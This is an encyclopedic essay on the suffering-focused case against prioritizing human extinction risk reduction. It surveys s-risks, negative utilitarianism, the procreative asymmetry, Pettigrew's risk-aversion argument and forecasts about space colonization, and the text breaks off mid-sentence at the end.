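# The suffering-focused case against prioritizing extinction risk reduction

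## The argument, its terms and its origins

The suffering-focused case against prioritizing extinction risk reduction is the argument that people who care about the distant future should put preventing large-scale suffering ahead of preventing human extinction. Many of these people prioritize preventing extinction because a humanity that survives could have a very long and populous future. A smaller group, including researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on worst-case risks from advanced AI, replies that such a future could also contain far more suffering than Earth ever has. The dispute arose within effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and much of the vocabulary comes from that movement.

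### The terms

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The philosopher William MacAskill proposed the word in 2017, partly because people had been describing the outlook as an interest in existential risk, even though one can care about the long-term future without thinking that extinction is the main concern. Most people on both sides of this dispute are longtermists, but they disagree about what would count as an improvement.

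The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, used the older term, "existential risk", for any risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This includes extinction risk, the risk that humanity and its descendants die out, as well as futures where people or their successors live on but fall permanently short of what they could have become. Writers often use the two terms interchangeably. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the scholarship, does so even though it lists irrecoverable collapse and some dystopian scenarios under existential risk.

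The usual longtermist case for preventing extinction starts from the premise that future people matter as much as people alive now. There could be a great many of them, and whether they ever exist may depend on what we do. Magnus Vinding's *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020), which defends the opposing priority, cites Bostrom's lower bound of 10^34 life-years for the biological human life that the reachable universe could sustain. If a surviving civilization used that capacity, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would add 10^28 life-years in expectation, and it is hard to think of a near-term cause that could match that.

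The calculation favours survival only if those life-years are on balance worth having. Bostrom raised this point in 2002, citing the myth in which Silenus tells King Midas that people would be better off never existing. If that were true, it would not be a disaster for humanity to choose to die out. Bostrom wrote that his category of sudden extinctions implicitly assumes that being alive is not worse than the alternative. Suffering-focused authors question that assumption about the future as a whole. They can accept that most lives are good for the people who live them and still doubt that the whole future is worth its worst parts.

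"Extinction" is also ambiguous. MacAskill distinguished two meanings in March 2025, for an online debate week that included the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025). Human extinction means that no member of the human lineage remains, including descendant species, post-humans and uploaded minds. Total extinction is the end of all Earth-originating intelligent life. Human extinction can happen without total extinction, for example if an AI takes over and runs its own civilization, or if another species evolves high intelligence in our place.

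How humans go extinct matters here because the suffering-focused worry is mostly about what happens in space. A pandemic that killed every human would leave nobody to settle other planets, at least until another species able to do so evolved, but an AI that killed us all might settle them itself. Bostrom's 2002 list of ways for Earth-originating intelligent life to end includes a badly programmed superintelligence, although a superintelligence that outlived us would itself be Earth-originating intelligent life.

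An s-risk, short for suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on a cosmic scale. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor gave what became a standard definition in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). They define an s-risk as a risk of events that bring about cosmically significant amounts of suffering, where "significant" means large relative to the future suffering that we can expect to influence. The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, uses a later formulation by Tobias Baumann, which requires severe suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. The two definitions can give different results, because to someone who already expects an enormous amount of future suffering, an event worse than all of Earth's history might still look small under the first definition.

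Neither definition limits how much happiness may exist alongside the suffering. Althaus and Gloor imagine an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10^35 happy ones. Only one being in ten billion is unhappy, and the future's potential is almost entirely intact, so the risk of this event is not an existential risk, except in the weak sense that things would have gone even better had those beings been happy too. Yet 10^25 is roughly a hundred trillion times the number of humans who have ever lived, so the risk is clearly an s-risk. Conversely, an existential risk need not be an s-risk. An asteroid that quickly ended all life on Earth would destroy humanity's potential without causing suffering on a cosmic scale.

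### The argument in four steps

Suffering-focused ethics covers moral views that give primary or special importance to preventing suffering. *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics* (Knutsson and Vinding, 2024) adds that the main concern is usually severe suffering rather than discomfort. These views include negative utilitarianism, which gives happiness less weight than suffering, or none, and views that combine a strong duty to prevent suffering with other duties. The argument against prioritizing extinction risk reduction starts from such views.

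1. Suffering has special moral weight: happiness makes up for it only at a steep rate or, in the worst cases, not at all.
2. If humanity survives, it or its successors will probably colonize space, and colonization would multiply the amount of suffering.
3. So survival may be bad in expectation, or at least securing it is not the best thing to work for.
4. So reducing s-risks should come before reducing extinction risk.

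A reader can accept the moral premise without the empirical one, or the reverse. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), Brian Tomasik argues that space colonization would increase suffering, and he allows that it would plausibly increase happiness too. A classical utilitarian, who weighs happiness and suffering equally, could agree with both claims and still want humanity to spread. Someone who gives suffering priority could share the philosopher David Pearce's hope that technology will one day abolish suffering throughout the living world, and want humanity to survive to do it.

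The third step joins two claims that need different amounts of support. The claim that survival is bad in expectation is a judgment about the whole future. Someone can hope that humanity lasts and still accept the other claim, that securing survival is not the best thing to work for, because it only compares uses of the next researcher or the next million dollars. That comparison does assume that people can do something useful about s-risks now, a premise missing from the numbered list. If they cannot, the fourth step fails even for someone who accepts the other three.

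### The exchange rate and the lottery

How much extra weight must suffering carry before survival turns bad? That depends on what one expects the future to contain. Althaus and Gloor state the relation with the help of an exchange rate, the number of units of happiness that a moral view requires to make up for one unit of suffering. Write H for the happiness that survival adds in expectation, S for the suffering it adds, and r for the exchange rate. The expected value of survival is then

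H − r × S,

and this is positive only if H / S is greater than r.

Suppose that H is 100 times S. On that forecast, survival is better than extinction at an exchange rate of 1 or 10, but worse at 1,000. On a lexical view, which holds that no amount of happiness can make up for some kinds of suffering, r is in effect infinite for those kinds. No finite ratio of H to S is then high enough if survival adds any such suffering in expectation. So two people can agree about what the future is likely to hold and still disagree sharply about extinction. Althaus and Gloor think that expected happiness exceeds expected suffering, plausibly by a good margin, when extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally.

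Both H and S are differences between a world with humanity and a world without it. If animals, aliens or an AI successor would suffer in our absence, S covers only the suffering our survival adds. S could even be negative, in which case our survival would reduce suffering.

A view can set a high exchange rate between happy and miserable lives and still approve of a future with vast suffering. Vinding imagines a population of 10^32, of whom 99.999999 percent are extremely happy and the rest live lives full of extreme suffering. That is about a hundred million happy lives for every miserable one. Even a view that required a million happy lives to outweigh each miserable one would approve of this future, with its 10^24 lives of extreme suffering.

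Nobody knows which future survival would bring, so Althaus and Gloor compare reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets over the possible futures. A tiny share of the tickets lead to utopias by almost anyone's standards. The better tickets bring vast happiness, possibly with some serious suffering. Althaus and Gloor compare this mixture to Omelas, the city in Ursula Le Guin's story whose happiness depends on one child's misery. The bad tickets bring suffering on an unprecedented scale. The more a buyer cares about suffering relative to happiness, the less attractive the lottery becomes.

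Some invented numbers make this concrete. Take ten equally likely tickets:

| Type of future | Tickets | Happiness per ticket | Suffering per ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utopia | 1 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Mixed | 6 | 100 | 5 |
| Bad | 3 | 10 | 100 |

Together the ten tickets hold 1,630 units of happiness and 330 of suffering, a ratio of just under 5. A buyer should want more tickets if their exchange rate is 2, but not if it is 6. The ratio has to be calculated from the totals because the utopia has no suffering to divide by, which would make an average of the ten separate ratios infinite. A single ticket holds more than half of the happiness. Althaus and Gloor similarly observe that most of the real future's expected happiness comes from a few unlikely scenarios, so the median future is less likely to be good than the average suggests.

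Suppose someone could halve the suffering in the three bad futures. The ratio would rise to about 9, the reluctant buyer would now be willing to buy a ticket, and the eager buyer would like the lottery even more. This is roughly the strategy that Althaus and Gloor recommend to people with suffering-focused values. They suggest leaving extinction risk reduction to others and working to reduce the suffering that the future might contain if humanity survives.

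### Three conclusions of different strength

Critics often object that suffering-focused views imply that we should end all sentient life. That is the strongest of three conclusions which the argument might support:

- Reducing extinction risk is not the top priority.
- Reducing extinction risk does harm in expectation.
- People should promote extinction.

The argument's main proponents agree on the weakest of these. Althaus and Gloor say that from a suffering-focused perspective, s-risks should come before extinction risks. Tomasik encourages people to make an intergalactic future more humane if it happens, rather than to ensure that it happens. Anthony DiGiovanni concluded in 2021 that the expected value of reducing extinction risk is not robustly positive, which is a weaker claim than saying it is negative. Knutsson would generally support preventing extinction only in ways that make severe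 suffering on a large scale less likely, or at any rate no more likely. That still allows a good deal of extinction prevention, including avoiding great wars.

Support for the claim of harm is more hedged. Tomasik thinks it more likely than not that human colonization of space would cause more suffering than it prevents, and Vinding calls colonization "probably very bad in expectation" on views that prioritize reducing suffering. These judgements about colonization don't settle whether work on extinction risk is harmful, because such work does more than change the odds of survival. Althaus and Gloor point out that efforts to make the world more stable plausibly improve the future as well as protecting it. They are more worried about disaster shelters, because a civilization rebuilt by a few survivors might have worse values and fiercer arms races.

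Gloor took up the same question in 2018. He called a view downside-focused if in practice it favours preventing bad futures, and upside-focused if it favours securing very good ones. He judged most work on extinction risk to be unpromising and possibly harmful from a downside-focused view. He made an exception for AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that pursue the goals people intend, which he thought was probably beneficial.

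None of these authors concludes that anyone should try to cause extinction. Vinding comes closest in theory: he grants that his stricter principles would, in a purely hypothetical case, favour painlessly ending sentient life if the only alternative were to let it continue with all its extreme suffering. In practice, he thinks any such attempt would probably increase suffering, partly by destroying cooperation. It is consistent to believe that reducing extinction risk does more harm than good, and to decline to fund it, while also opposing attempts to cause extinction.

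### How the argument developed

Tomasik wrote the first version of his essay in December 2011, prompted by a question from Rob Wiblin, and kept revising it until 2019. Althaus and Gloor credit him with essentially coining the term for risks of this kind. He also advises cooperating with people who want humanity to spread, an idea that Carl Shulman pressed on him. Tomasik says he resisted it at first, then decided that Shulman was right.

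Althaus and Gloor followed in September 2016, writing for what is now the Center on Long-Term Risk. They presented s-risk reduction as a neglected cause that many moral views could support, and at the time they knew of no other organization that focused mainly on it. In his 2018 essay, Gloor examined what downside-focused views imply for particular kinds of work, including AI alignment. Half of Vinding's 2020 book is about the moral case, and half is about how to reduce suffering in practice. Vinding was once a classical utilitarian, and he writes that he used to reject suffering-focused arguments out of hand.

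DiGiovanni's 2021 critique engages most directly with the other side. It responds to an essay in which Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argued that reducing extinction risk has positive expected value, and it disputes both their moral assumptions and their forecast of what our descendants would do. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (2023), DiGiovanni conceded that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. By December 2025 the center was directing most of its research at the narrower problem of reducing conflict and promoting cooperation in interactions that involve powerful AI systems.

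## Why preventing suffering might outweigh creating happiness

Defenders of the argument agree that suffering has special moral weight but disagree about what kind. On some versions, almost any long future would be worse than none, while on others a mostly happy future would be acceptable.

### The procreative asymmetry

Most people think it would be wrong to have a child who was certain to live in agony. Far fewer think it would be wrong for a couple not to have a child who would be happy. The philosopher Jan Narveson pointed out this difference in 1967, and later wrote that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Jeff McMahan called it "the Asymmetry" in 1981. *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (Frick 2014) defines it as the view that we have strong moral reason not to create a life that we can foresee won't be worth living, but no moral reason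 to create a life just because it would be worth living.

The usual argument is that a miserable person has a complaint against whoever created them, whereas if we fail to create a happy person, nobody exists to complain. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, shows that if we have no reason to create happy people, the vast number of future lives that extinction would prevent no longer counts against it. The main thing wrong with extinction would then be that it would kill about eight billion of us.

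On one reading of the asymmetry, the good lives in a future do nothing to make up for the bad ones. Thomas imagines that Adam, who stands for the present generation, can live alone or can add three people: Eve and Cain, who would have good lives, and Abel, whose life would be slightly bad. On this reading, Abel has a complaint if he exists, while nobody has a complaint if Adam lives alone. The same reasoning counts against practically any long future, because some of its lives will inevitably be bad.

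On the other reading, good lives can cancel bad ones without adding any value of their own. Thomas finds this fairly plausible and borrows Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that require us to act and reasons that only justify it. The good lives of Eve and Cain don't require Adam to create anyone, but they may justify creating all three.

### The types of negative utilitarianism

Negative utilitarians give suffering more weight wherever it occurs, including in the lives of people who already exist. Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, an essay from 2013, distinguishes four types:

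- Absolute: only suffering counts.
- Lexical: happiness counts too, but no amount of it can outweigh any suffering, however slight.
- Lexical threshold: there is some amount of suffering that no happiness can outweigh.
- Weak: happiness can always outweigh suffering, but suffering counts for more.

Suppose survival would lead to 100 billion future lives. Of these, 99 billion are good, at +10 each, and 1 billion are terrible, at −100 each. Extinction would lead to no future lives, which we can score as zero.

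| View | Value of this future compared with extinction |
|---|---|
| Equal weighting (classical utilitarianism) | +890 billion |
| Weak, with suffering weighted tenfold | −10 billion |
| Absolute | −100 billion |
| Asymmetry, where happy lives can cancel miserable ones | 0 |
| Asymmetry, where they cannot | −100 billion |
| Lexical | Bad, however many happy lives we add |
| Lexical threshold, crossed at −100 | Bad, however many happy lives we add |

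Under the weak view, small changes could reverse the result. Two billion more happy lives would turn the total from −10 billion to +10 billion, and so would a slightly lower exchange rate. Under the lexical views, neither change would reverse the result. However, a threshold view with its threshold at −200 wouldn't automatically rule this future out, so much depends on how bad the worst lives are.

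### Happiness at the price of torment

Classical utilitarians add up happiness and subtract suffering, so for them enough happiness can make up for any amount of torment. This implies what population ethicists call the Very Repugnant Conclusion. In one example, the first population has 100 billion people with wonderful lives, at +100 each. The second has 100 billion people with terrible lives, at −100 each, and 30 quadrillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at +0.001 each. The totals are 10 trillion and 20 trillion, so classical utilitarians have to prefer the second population. Giving suffering ten times as much weight doesn't avoid the problem, because the second population would still have the higher total if it had more than 110 quadrillion barely good lives.

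DiGiovanni's 2021 critique uses a Perfection Dominance Principle to answer the suggestion that the only problem is how mediocre the extra lives are. The principle holds, roughly, that a world where everyone has a perfect life is better than any world with a great many lives of extreme suffering, whatever else that world contains, even if everyone else in it is blissful. Classical utilitarians must reject the principle. They can object that it seems to rank a perfect village above a flourishing galaxy if enough people in the galaxy are in torment, even if those people are a tiny minority.

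Vinding's case depends less on huge populations. In his 2020 book, he argues that the interests of those in extreme suffering should come before anything else, partly because they experience it as unbearable and happiness elsewhere does nothing to relieve it. He also argues that the absence of a happy experience has no comparable victim. He develops this in his 2022 reply to Ord, *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*, published by the Center for Reducing Suffering. There he asks us to imagine an empty world and choose between creating blissful beings and perfectly untroubled ones. He doubts that choosing the untroubled beings would be wrong, since none of them would be bothered by the lack of bliss.

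One objection is that people sometimes go through terrible pain and later say it was worth it. Vinding replies that the moments of suffering are still in a harmed state, and that it isn't clear how happy moments at other times could make up for them. Whether this convinces you probably depends on whether you judge well-being by individual moments or by whole lives.

### Mogensen's derivation of a lexical threshold

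Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives a lexical threshold from premises that many people would accept one at a time. He doesn't endorse the conclusion. Call a life "lousy" if it is almost but not quite worth living. The premises are:

- Of any two populations, one is at least as good as the other (completeness).
- If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C (transitivity).
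- People whom a choice doesn't affect make no difference to which option is better (separability).
- Some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lousy lives.
- However many good lives we add to the world, adding enough lousy lives along with them makes things worse than adding nobody.

It follows that even one tortured life is worse than any number of lousy ones. Suppose instead that one tortured life were at least as good as, say, a thousand lousy ones. Then, by separability and transitivity, two tortured lives would be at least as good as 2,000 lousy ones, and ten billion tortured lives would be at least as good as ten trillion lousy ones. That contradicts the fourth premise.

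However many blissful lives are added, the fifth premise implies that also adding some number of lousy lives would make the whole addition bad. Replacing those lousy lives with a single tortured one would make it even worse. So no number of blissful lives can make up for one tortured life. If the future will contain even one such life, it would be better if nobody else ever came into existence.

Mogensen expects many readers to find this conclusion unacceptable, but he mentions two ways to soften it. We could set the threshold at suffering so extreme that perhaps nobody will ever experience it. The conclusion also only ranks outcomes, and we may have strong reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on how good the outcome is.

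Avoiding the conclusion by rejecting a premise is harder. Mogensen can't take rejecting transitivity seriously. If we reject separability, how well the ancient Egyptians lived could affect whether we should have children. He finds rejecting completeness plausible, but that still leaves a version of the argument in which ten billion tortured lives, rather than one, cannot be compensated for. If we should expect 10^28 future people, as one estimate he cites has it, each person's chance of a tortured life would have to be below one in 10^18 to keep the expected number of tortured lives under ten billion.

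That leaves the last two premises. Anyone who rejects the fifth must hold that some lives are so good that they justify any number of lousy ones. The natural way to reject the fourth is to say that enough lousy lives would be worse than ten billion tortured ones. Classical utilitarians already believe this, so the argument gives them little reason to change their minds. The argument is a much bigger problem for people who find that claim repugnant and want humanity to survive.

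Some philosophers think Omelas, the happy city that depends on one child's misery, supports a lexical view, on which some suffering is too bad for any amount of happiness to outweigh. Mogensen suspects we are really reacting to the use of the child. When he imagines a child suffering in a distant country, where the only way to help would destroy the city's happiness, he no longer feels that the happiness is insufficient to outweigh the suffering.

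### Ord's objections and the replies

Ord challenges the absolute view by imagining a joyful utopia about to become a place whose only pleasures are mild ones, muzak and potatoes. An absolute negative utilitarian wouldn't care whether this happened. Ord then challenges the lexical view by adding one thorn prick to the utopia. A lexical negative utilitarian would sacrifice nearly all the utopia's happiness to prevent that prick.

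Vinding thinks both cases rely on status quo bias, our tendency to favour whatever already exists, because they describe the loss of something people have. He intends his empty-world comparison to remove this bias. It probably weakens the first case, but the thorn case is harder to dismiss, because many people would accept one pricked thumb for the sake of a utopia even when starting from an empty world.

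Ord objects to lexical thresholds by considering a series of levels of suffering, from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If each level is only finitely many times worse than the one below it, then agony is only finitely many times worse than a pinprick. A happy year can outweigh a pinprick, so enough happiness can outweigh the agony. To avoid this conclusion, Ord says, we must believe in a strange jump, such as a barely noticeable increase in pain that makes things infinitely worse.

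Knutsson (2016) denies that there has to be a sharp jump. Extreme suffering may have a blurred boundary, just as some people are bald and others aren't, though no single hair makes the difference. He also suggests that the value of happiness could have a ceiling. If happiness can never add up to more than 1 million units of value, it can outweigh suffering worth −500,000 but not suffering worth −2 million. Vinding objects to the assumption that we can represent value with ordinary numbers and add them up, because it rules out lexical views from the start. These replies show that Ord hasn't refuted the lexical view. But even if the boundary is blurred, someone who holds that view has to accept that at some point no amount of slightly milder suffering can be as bad as the more severe kind.

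Ord's main objection applies to all four types. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in exchange for 10 units of happiness, where units measure the effect on a person's wellbeing. The trade would make everyone better off. But if the weak view gives suffering ten times the weight of happiness, the trade's value is 10 − 50 = −40, and the view forbids it.

Knutsson and Vinding both question Ord's everyday examples, such as going to the gym, which may involve no real suffering and may prevent some later. Knutsson offers a clearer example, in which someone agrees to be made ill for money and spends it on better champagne. He is willing to call that imprudent. More importantly, defenders of the weak view can hold that suffering is worse for the person as well as morally worse. The trade then doesn't make everyone better off, and the objection fails. But these defenders must sometimes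 hold that people are wrong about what is good for them. Vinding points out that classical utilitarians must do this too, when people refuse intense suffering that enough pleasure would supposedly outweigh.

### The world-destruction objection

In 1958 R. N. Smart argued that a negative utilitarian who could destroy the world painlessly would have a duty to do it. In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) replies that traditional utilitarians have the same problem. Their theory implies that it would be right to painlessly kill everyone on Earth, even if Earth were already a paradise, and replace us with beings whose total wellbeing would be slightly greater. Knutsson finds this more objectionable than Smart's case, because killing to prevent harm seems easier to justify than killing to create extra happiness. The reply works against critics who are traditional utilitarians, but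 not against those who reject both theories because either could require killing everyone.

The violence also makes it hard to tell what we are reacting to. Roger Crisp leaves it out in the New Statesman (2021) by asking whether we should deflect an asteroid that would end all life on Earth. Many people would still say yes without hesitation. But according to the philosopher Christopher Meacham, whom Knutsson quotes, cases like this bring in intuitions unrelated to how happiness compares with suffering, such as those about the right to have children or the value of the species.

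Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, worries that the intuition that extinction is the worst outcome would make it worse than survival even in many cases where survival made life much worse for some or many people.

### Survey evidence and biases

Public opinion partly supports giving priority to suffering. In *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Lucius Caviola, David Althaus, Andreas Mogensen and Geoffrey Goodwin ran nine experiments with 5,776 participants in total. Participants thought that a population needed more happy people than unhappy people to be good overall, which fits a weak priority for suffering. But they also thought it was good to create new happy people, which contradicts the procreative asymmetry's claim that there is no moral reason to do so. Some of their judgements were hard to defend. For instance, they preferred to add suffering people to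 an already miserable world if this raised average welfare.

Such intuitions may be unreliable because people are bad at feeling the difference between a million and a billion, which psychologists call scope neglect. Ord thinks this explains why nothing seems able to outweigh the horrors of Auschwitz, since we can't properly imagine the happiness of billions. But we can't properly imagine the suffering of billions either. Vinding adds that the intuition that many small goods must add up to outweigh a great evil is no more trustworthy than our intuitions about large numbers. He also thinks people avoid suffering-focused views because the views are disturbing and expressing them can have bad social consequences. Nobody has shown which of these biases has the larger effect.

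### The asymmetry under uncertainty

All of these comparisons treat the future as known. To handle uncertainty, Thomas proposes three principles. Roughly, it shouldn't matter whether a person gets a given pair of payoffs when a coin lands heads or tails, which person gets them, or whether we multiply the number of people with the same interests. He proves that, given these principles, what a theory implies when outcomes are known determines what it implies when they are uncertain.

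Suppose that survival leads to the future in the table if a coin lands heads, and to one with a total of −500 billion if it lands tails. One approach applies the cancelling rule to each outcome and then averages the results. Heads then counts as zero and tails as −500 billion, so the value of survival is −250 billion. On this approach, any real chance of a bad future counts against survival, and good futures add nothing in its favor.

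The theory that Thomas sketches first averages over the possible outcomes. The expected total is +195 billion, so future lives count neither for nor against survival, leaving only the interest of people alive today in not being killed. If the expected total were negative, it would count against survival, and we would have to weigh it against that interest.

Despite the score of zero, improving the future still matters on this theory. Between two futures of the same size, raising the 1 billion terrible lives from −100 to +10 counts for the full 110 billion, even if the happier lives belong to different people. Thomas concludes that a great many views would support efforts to reduce the number and severity of bad future lives.

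### Risk aversion without special weight for suffering

Another argument gives suffering no extra weight. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (published in *The Monist* in 2024), Pettigrew (2022) assumes that the worst pain is exactly as bad as the greatest pleasure is good, and changes only how we deal with risk. Many decision theorists think it can be rational to prefer a safe option to a gamble with a slightly higher expected value, and Pettigrew argues that this applies to moral choices too.

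Pettigrew uses a theory from the philosopher Lara Buchak, in which an outcome's weight depends on its probability and on where it ranks from worst to best. That weight is R(p) − R(q), where p is the probability of doing at least that well, q is the probability of doing better, and R represents one's attitude to risk. His values and probabilities are below, with the weights that follow if R(p) = p^1.5.

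| Future | Value in very happy life-years | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 32 million |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | About 99% | About 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | About 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | About 1 in 6.7 million |

The happy future is a hundred times more likely than the miserable one, but it gets about a fifth of the weight. A donor who maximizes expected value should therefore pay to prevent extinction, while this risk-averse donor should pay to bring it about peacefully. The risk-averse donor is not extremely cautious, only about as cautious as a birdwatcher who would rather be sure of seeing 35 new species than take an even chance of seeing 100 or none.

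Pettigrew goes further and argues that even people who like risk should choose cautiously here, because their choice affects others who may not like it. He compares them to a climber leading a roped group, who should turn back if some members wouldn't accept the danger. He recognizes that many readers will take his conclusion as a reason to reject the longtermist's moral assumptions, and he takes no position on whether they should.

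Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, suggest that the intuition that the climber should turn back is more naturally explained by the belief that it is wrong to expose others to a serious risk of harm without their consent. They claim only that such a duty fits common intuitions better than giving extra weight to cautious attitudes does, not that the duty exists. They add that we can't simply defer to future people's attitudes to risk, because our choices affect which people will exist and what their attitudes will be.

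Their most important objection applies whatever attitude to risk we should take, including strong risk aversion. If we can reduce the chance of a long miserable future by a given amount, it is better to do so by making a happy or middling future more likely than by making extinction more likely. They also doubt that anyone could hasten extinction peacefully. The realistic means include war and dangerous technology, which could make a long miserable future more likely.

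## Whether human survival would increase suffering

Even if suffering has extra moral weight, whether human survival is bad depends on how much suffering it would add. That amount depends almost entirely on what our descendants, or whoever replaced them, would do in space, because the reachable universe could hold vastly more minds than Earth.

### What our descendants might create

Tomasik describes several ways space colonization could multiply suffering even if humans kept control of it. People might spread wildlife by making planets such as Mars habitable or by sending capsules of microbes to other stars. Most wild animals die painful deaths soon after birth, so a planet full of them could contain a great deal of suffering. But terraforming would take thousands of years, and Tomasik expects human-level digital minds to be developed long before then.

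Artificial minds might suffer too. A civilization that wanted to know what kinds of aliens exist could simulate evolution on many kinds of planets, perhaps in enough detail for the simulated animals to feel pain. It could also simulate battles to plan a war. Tomasik uses the term "suffering subroutines" for components of AI systems that do useful work and resemble the brain's pain mechanisms closely enough to suffer. This could happen without anyone being cruel if the components were profitable and few people cared about their suffering. He adds that most future suffering may come from something nobody has thought of yet.

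Tomasik puts the probability that colonization would cause more suffering than it prevents at about 70%. This estimate excludes happiness and any compromises that people worried about suffering might negotiate. One of his main reasons is that life on planets uses very little of the available energy. Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light. If a civilization captured all of the Sun's light and produced only a millionth as much suffering per unit of light as Earth's wildlife does, it would still produce about 2,000 times as much suffering as that wildlife. If there were only a 5% chance that digital minds can suffer at all, the expected suffering would still be about 100 times as much.

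### What our descendants might want

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), are more hopeful because they expect future agents to have some influence over these outcomes. They compare what those agents will want for others with what we would want after careful reflection. The two might largely agree, or future agents might care about things to which we are indifferent. They are much less likely to want exactly what we find bad. Even a paperclip maximizer, the standard example of an AI with a pointless goal, has no objection to flourishing life.

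Indifference can do enormous harm, however. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give the example of factory farming, which exists because people want meat, not because they want animals to suffer. They reply that even a little concern for sentient beings used as tools could greatly reduce their suffering, and that agents who deliberately create happy minds would probably outnumber those who deliberately create miserable ones. This supports the claim that the future might contain more happiness than suffering, but gives much less reason to think that colonization would reduce suffering. They accept that on strongly suffering-focused views, colonizing an otherwise empty universe looks bad.

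Forecasts that extrapolate from today's world can change from positive to negative depending on how much weight each being gets. In one model, spreading humans and animals through space has positive value if each being counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but negative value if each counts in proportion to the square root of that number, which gives small animals more weight.

In a 2021 reply, DiGiovanni doubts that moral progress will protect future minds. Someone in 1921 who expected such progress to prevent a large increase in human-caused suffering would have failed to foresee factory farming, and people may find it even harder to empathize with artificial minds than with chickens. DiGiovanni also expects values that favour more life to spread most successfully, which would increase suffering as a byproduct. Many longtermists believe that a good future requires many things to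 go right together. If so, it may be much harder to create than a bad one, since intense pain is bad on its own.

### Relieving suffering that already exists

Perhaps the universe already contains beings in need of help, such as alien animals. Our descendants might then prevent more suffering than they cause. Brauner and Grosse-Holz offer a rough estimate of this, which they describe as wild guesses:

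- There is a 20% chance that the universe is already full of beings or things we would care about on reflection.
- If it is, altruists will spend 25% of their resources on relieving what is bad and the rest on creating new value.
- Future agents will spend 40 units of resources altruistically for every unit they spend anti-altruistically, that is, on things we would find bad.
- A unit of resources can relieve as much suffering as it can create.

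So for every unit that goes into creating suffering, the expected amount that goes into relieving it is 40 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 2 units. DiGiovanni grants the other assumptions but thinks the ratio of altruistic to anti-altruistic effort is at most 10 to 1. That gives at most 10 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.5 units, so our descendants would create at least twice as much suffering as they relieved. The two effects are equal at 20 to 1, and nobody has the evidence to determine whether the true ratio is above or below that.

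A larger problem is that the estimate counts only suffering that agents create on purpose. Most of Tomasik's simulations and subroutines would cause suffering as a side effect. If side effects added one unit of suffering for each unit created on purpose, the 40 to 1 ratio would only break even. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call their result an upper bound, because the universe may not contain enough suffering to use up the resources set aside for relieving it.

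### Leaving the decision to our descendants

Both sides think the option-value argument for survival is weak. The argument is that, since we know so little, it is best to survive and let wiser descendants decide whether to colonize space, because extinction would permanently rule out that choice.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate the problem with invented numbers. Suppose suffering-focused ethics is right, and colonization would be worth −10 if good agents controlled the future and −100 if indifferent agents did. Good agents who worked out the correct ethics would stay at home, which would raise the value of their future from −10 to 0, but indifferent agents would colonize anyway. If each kind of agent is equally likely, the option to stay at home improves the expected value only from −55 to −50, because the only agents who would use it are those whose colonization would do less harm.

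Even good agents would need to understand the consequences of expanding into space, resist the economic rewards and coordinate well enough to stop everyone else from leaving Earth. In a separate model, Brauner and Grosse-Holz assumed with 90% confidence that the future's value would be between −0.9 and 0.9, and found that the option not to expand was worth only 0.07.

Tomasik expects future people to make the wrong choice much of the time. He thinks that if they discovered a huge new source of computing power, most would use it to run more minds, some of which might suffer terribly. DiGiovanni adds that a civilization that realized its mistake after colonization had begun would have much less power to stop it.

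### Wild animals left on Earth

If humans died out, most other animals might well live on. Pilz, Bergman and colleagues, in another response to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, distinguish between disasters that end all life on Earth and those that kill only humans. Ending all life would also end the suffering of wild animals, but killing only humans would remove the one species that might someday relieve it.

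So far, humans have affected wild animals mainly by destroying their habitats, which has reduced their populations. If wild animals' lives contain more suffering than happiness, habitat loss has probably reduced suffering, and human extinction would let their populations recover. Our descendants might also improve wild animals' lives directly, as people already do by vaccinating some of them against rabies. DiGiovanni considers this one of the best suffering-focused reasons to want humanity to survive, but expects environmentalists to resist large-scale intervention.

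The possible gain is also limited to one planet. DiGiovanni imagines a one-in-a-million chance that humans spread wildlife, or simulations of it, on the scale of a million Earths. In expectation, that adds one Earth's worth of wildlife, which is the most our descendants could remove from Earth. If the chance is higher, survival would be worse for wild animals in expectation, unless our descendants also help animals elsewhere.

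### If someone else colonizes space

Human extinction would prevent less suffering if somebody else colonized space in our place. Suppose colonization by our descendants would cause D units of suffering. Without us, others would colonize the same region with probability p, and they would cause x times as much suffering. The expected suffering without us is then p × x × D. Survival reduces suffering only if this is greater than D, which means that

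x > 1 / p.

If p is 30%, as Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess, the others would have to be more than 3.3 times as bad as us. If they arrived later and reached less of space, they would have to be even worse.

Tomasik made a similar calculation for aliens. He supposed that colonization guided by humane values would cause 0.5 units of suffering and colonization by aliens 1 unit, which makes x equal to 2. But humane values might lose control of Earth's future, to a rogue AI for example, and he considered several versions of that possibility:

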